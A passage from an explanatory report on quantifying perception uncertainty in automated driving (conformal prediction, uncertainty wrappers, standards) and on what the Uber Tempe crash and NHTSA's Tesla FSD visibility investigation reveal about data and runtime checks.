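Conformal prediction also works with an unchanged model and a separate calibration set, but it produces a set of possible answers instead of an error probability. The guarantee, as ANITI (2024), a French AI research institute, presents it, is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new input, Y the correct answer, C(X) the set of answers and α a risk level that the user chooses. With α = 0.05, the set contains the correct sign at least 95% of the time.

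In a common version, engineers subtract the network's score for the correct class from 1 for each of 999 calibration images. They use the 950th smallest result as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every class with a score of at least 0.15. For a blurred sign with scores of 0.55 for "50", 0.30 for "80" and 0.10 for "60", the set is {50, 80}. The planning software can then choose the lower limit, which is more useful than knowing only that "50" might be wrong.

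The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition, but a summer calibration set followed by a winter drive does not. Neighbouring video frames mixed with frames from other drives also violate it. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't remove the wrapper's problems with unrepresentative data and repeated images.

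The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If 10% of the images show rain, the sets could contain the right answer in 97% of dry images but only 77% of rainy ones and still reach 95% overall. The wrapper's separate leaves show such a difference for the factors it measures.

Small calibration sets cause another difficulty, because the guarantee also averages over the possible calibration sets. With 50 calibration images and a 95% target, about one predictor in twenty would include the right answer in less than 91% of cases. With 1,000 images, that figure rises to about 94%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses the small-data case and warns against training a second deep network to predict the first one's errors, because nothing guarantees that the second network's estimates are reliable.

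Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* and found that wrappers gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of both methods adapted best to different inputs and came closest to the specified coverage under different conditions. The comparison comes from the wrapper's own developers, but the result is plausible because each method did well at the task it was built for. A car that must choose one speed limit can use either a single answer or a set, but a set containing both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" is of little use to an emergency brake that has only those two options.

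### Seven factors behind perceptual uncertainty

Both methods estimate how often a model is wrong without establishing why. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) traces the possible causes through the whole process of building and using a perception component. Czarnecki and Salay start from engineering measurement, where practitioners largely replaced claims of accuracy with estimates of uncertainty because the true value is generally unknowable. The standard guide on measurement requires practitioners to identify and assess every source of uncertainty, and Czarnecki and Salay want the same for perception.

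They describe perception as a triangle that connects the real world, the sensor data and a concept such as "pedestrian". One triangle represents development, where people choose scenes, record and label them, and train a model. Another represents operation, where the model interprets new scenes. Uncertainty can enter at seven points:

| Factor | Example with traffic signs | Treatment in a wrapper |
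|---|---|---|
| Unclear concept | Does a speed-limit sticker on a lorry count as a sign? | None |
| Gaps in the development scenes | Few images show snow-covered signs | Higher bounds for scarce conditions, scope check for missing ones |
| Ambiguous situation | A branch hides half the sign | Quality factor, if the car can measure it |
| Sensor properties | The camera has low resolution | Quality factor |
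| Labelling errors | An annotator reads a distant 80 as 60 | None |
| Uncertainty about what the model learned | The network relies on the sign's background | Average error rate in each leaf |
| Mismatch between development and operation | The car crosses a border | Scope estimate |

Applying the framework shows that the wrapper's calibration depends on correct labels, because an output counts as an error when it differs from its label. If 10 of the 1,000 images in the dry, sharp leaf have wrong labels and the recogniser reads all the signs correctly, 10 correct answers count as errors and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.7%. It is more dangerous if the annotators and the recogniser both read a partly hidden 80 as 60, because the error is then not counted and the bound is too low.

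Czarnecki and Salay recommend assessing ambiguous situations, sensor properties, model uncertainty and operational mismatch on the road as well as during development. A wrapper can at least partly address these factors. Unclear concepts and labelling errors need attention before calibration, for instance through expert reviews and statistics on how often labellers disagree. The position paper contains no measurements, so its framework helps engineers find causes of uncertainty but doesn't establish how much each one contributes.

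### From a data attribute to an error probability

In a quality model, "rain" or "low resolution" describes data. In a wrapper, the same attribute determines an error probability at the moment of use. The example dataset shows the difference. Only 0.5% of its frames show rain at night, and a measure of representativeness reports this shortage once, before release. The example detector missed 10 of the 125 test pedestrians in these conditions, so a leaf for rainy nights would have a 95% bound of about 13%. For fine nights, with 190 misses among 6,000 pedestrians, the bound would be 3.6%. Whenever the car detects rain and darkness, the planning software could receive the higher figure and slow down. (Both bounds treat pedestrians as independent, so they are too low.)

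Missed pedestrians are harder to handle than misread signs because the wrapper has no bounding box to attach an uncertainty estimate to. In the simulator study, Gerber and colleagues knew the distance of every pedestrian, including those that YOLOv3 missed. A real car has no distance for a person it hasn't detected. It can still use weather and light to estimate how often the detector misses people in such conditions, but that estimate applies to the whole frame and doesn't indicate whether anyone is there.

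Engineers must also decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. For example, if the uncertainty about a new speed limit exceeds 1%, the planner might keep to the lower of the old and new limits. Czarnecki and Salay would derive such a threshold from the crash risk in each driving situation.

Uncertainty wrappers have begun to appear in industry and standards. Fraunhofer IESE applied one to an existing component of the automotive engineering firm IAV, according to its project page *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*. In January 2024, DIN published DIN SPEC 92005, a specification on uncertainty in machine learning. It defines terms, sets requirements for estimating uncertainty and uses wrappers as an example of how to meet them, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. Kläs was deputy chair of the group that wrote the specification, so the example is not an independent endorsement.

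An international specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223, is to cover the whole life cycle of an AI system. According to DIN's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, the project began in August 2024 under a joint working group on functional safety and AI. According to the proposal, which BSI published for comment, none of the nine related standards it lists treats uncertainty quantification in detail. Neither ISO/IEC 25012 nor ISO/IEC 25059 is among them.

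## Two perception failures on public roads

Simulators and benchmark images can show whether a check works in principle, but real crashes are a harder test. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after detecting her but misjudging what she was and where she was going. In a later series of crashes, Tesla's driver-assistance system was running in glare, fog or airborne dust. The federal agencies that investigated did not assess either system against a quality model, so any judgement about which checks would have caught the problems is an interpretation of the public record.

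### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself along a dry, lit road at about 72 km/h, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was crossing on foot and pushing a bicycle, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

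| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
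| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's class to predict where the object was heading. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it refined this prediction with the object's earlier positions, called the tracking history. The software discarded that history whenever the class changed. It assumed no destination for objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

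Between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact, the software restarted its tracking of the woman without any history at least six times. She was walking across the left lane, but until the last second and a half the software predicted either that she was standing still or, when her classification had stayed the same for a moment, that she was moving along the lane.

The NTSB says the system never classed her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design didn't account for jaywalkers. But it also says that the software, while assuming no destination for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, could still predict a crossing from her measured speed if it kept classing her as a pedestrian. This gap in the design therefore doesn't fully explain why the system took her for a vehicle and then a bicycle.

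The car detected her early enough to stop. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car was about 50 metres away when the software first used lidar data to classify her as a bicycle. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits. But the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 22 metres remained. Even immediate braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken nearly 27 metres from that speed.

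The software then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. It did not allow maximum braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

### Causes outside perception

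The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had also reduced its crews from two people to one. The NTSB attributed the crash partly to the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and partly to Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

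Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are optimistic, but they suggest that a second, independent system could have compensated for the first system's errors.

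After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the revised system would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If that is right, the sensors had supplied enough information, and the fault was in how the software processed it.

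### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. In four reported crashes, a Tesla had entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD running. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury.

FSD relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to recognise when conditions such as glare or dust degrade the camera images, and then warn the driver. This degradation detection checks input quality at runtime, and it became the focus of the investigation.

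By March 2026, NHTSA was examining nine crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

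NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto says is required before the agency can pursue a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. In its summary of the analysis, NHTSA raises concerns about both the original degradation detection and the updated version.

### Tesla's reply and the open questions

Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. It concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak defence, since the update might not have prevented those three crashes and would have made no difference in the other six. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced a way of processing camera data called direct photon counting, which it said eliminated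 the degradation from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

Tesla says on its website that drivers must actively supervise FSD, but its other public statements are harder to reconcile with a system that needs help in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 24 questions sent in July, quotes Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this and similar statements match the system's capabilities. It adds that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded those capabilities.

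Several of the questions deal with matters that a quality model would cover:

- How many images of fog, glare and airborne dust do the training, validation and test sets for the degradation detection contain?
- How many degraded conditions does the software detect or miss, how often does it raise a false alarm, and what threshold does it use?
- How far away can FSD detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare?
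- Which conditions can it not recognise, and how long does it take to recognise the others and alert the driver?

NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asked about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers knew.

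Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including the one about the radar document but not the one about dataset counts. Tesla can request confidential treatment for its answers, and NHTSA's published filings contain none of the requested performance figures. By early December 2026, the agency had not announced a recall or an end to the investigation.

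### Four checks applied to both failures

The two cases allow a comparison of four kinds of check, although missing information limits what one can conclude:

| Check | Tempe | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of individual records | Could not expose the path rules; label quality not public | Could expose gaps in crash records; label quality not public |
| Representativeness | Might have revealed too few people pushing bicycles; make-up of the data not public | Might have revealed too little glare, fog or dust; counts not public |
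| Specified operating conditions | Could have led to a test that exposed the fault | Could have set visibility limits; internal limits not public |
| Runtime estimate of input quality | Probably no useful warning | Present, but failed to warn or warned too late |

Record-level measures such as those for ISO/IEC 25012 can detect a wrong or missing label, but not a rule that discards tracking history. Inconsistent labels for people pushing bicycles may still have contributed to the changing classes in Tempe, but this is speculation because the NTSB's report doesn't describe the training labels.

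The same characteristics would have been more useful for checking the model's output, which ISO/IEC 5259-2 also covers. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. A script could have checked consistency on those drives, without labels, by counting how often each tracked object changed class. A high count would have given engineers a reason to examine what the software did after each change, though it would not have been alarming in itself, since distant objects are hard to classify.

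Tesla's clearest data defect in the public record is in its crash reports. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. ISO/IEC 25012 is well suited to structured records like these. A completeness check on the visibility field of each crash record could have shown Tesla that its count was unreliable. The check would not have prevented the first crash, but better records might have revealed the pattern before later ones.

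### People and conditions missing from the data

Checking representativeness requires knowing who uses the road. In June 2018, at the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours on about 150 metres of the road where the crash happened. A nearby event probably inflated the numbers, but people clearly walked there even though the road had no pavements. A target based only on crosswalks would have left them out.

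If Uber had compared its training data with such a count, it might have found too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, provided that the labels recorded this attribute. Adding examples might have made the classification more stable, but it would not have changed the rule that discarded an object's history. Even a perfectly representative dataset could therefore have left the car vulnerable to other objects that were hard to classify.

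In Tesla's case, the counts by condition that NHTSA requested would reveal a severe shortage of examples, but the agency would also need to know how many separate drives the images came from.

### What the operating conditions left out

Uber's written restrictions covered speed, road type, weather and road surface. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the restrictions permitted all lighting conditions, including night. The car was therefore within its operational design domain when it hit the pedestrian. The restrictions described the roads in some detail but not how people on them might behave.

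If engineers had specified "pedestrians cross away from crosswalks" as a condition the car must handle, they would have needed to require the car to predict such crossings and test that it did. A dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed test track might have exposed the fault before the car reached a public road. Because the car reported no sensor or system failure, this is the kind of triggering condition that engineers should look for under ISO 21448. The standard's predecessor appeared only in 2019, but engineers could have tested for a jaywalker without it. The NTSB similarly found that Uber did not adequately manage "the anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations.

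The specification for a camera-based system should relate visibility to speed. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 110 metres before stopping. If fog reduces the distance at which FSD can detect a stopped vehicle to 60 metres, the car has to slow down or alert the driver well before anything appears in its path. Tesla may have such limits internally, but its claim that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions" doesn't suggest that drivers would know about them.

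### Runtime checks and false alarms

An estimate of input quality would probably not have helped in Tempe. It had been dark for the whole trip, so a warning based on darkness would not have singled out the seconds before the crash. The cameras recorded the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar had detected her more than five seconds before impact.

Uncertainty about the output would have been a better warning sign. The system assigned three classes to one object within four seconds. An uncertainty wrapper that compares successive outputs would probably have produced a higher uncertainty estimate, but someone would first have had to calibrate it on similar cases. The planner would also have had to respond to that estimate, for instance by slowing down for any persistent unidentified object. Uber's planner, however, did not treat unidentified objects outside the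 car's path as obstacles.

Tesla's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on a list of safeguards, because the car had the right kind of check, a monitor of input quality. An assessor who asked only whether that monitor existed would have recorded the safeguard as present. The useful evidence would have been the share of degraded conditions the monitor missed, measured separately for glare, fog and dust, and how many seconds of warning it gave. That share can't be calculated from the nine crashes, because they don't include the occasions when the monitor worked and the driver took over.

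A monitor that uses the same cameras as the detector can also be misled by the same images. Fog that hides a stationary lorry can leave an image that looks much like an empty road. A radar could detect an object where the camera shows none, so Tesla may have lost an independent check as well as a sensor when it removed the radar. It is impossible to tell from the published summaries whether radar would have made a difference in any of the nine crashes.

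False alarms complicate any such warning. Uber delayed braking because of them, and NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether the changes caused more missed detections. Public crash records will not show whether they did. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in federal records limit what outsiders can learn about crashes involving Tesla's systems.
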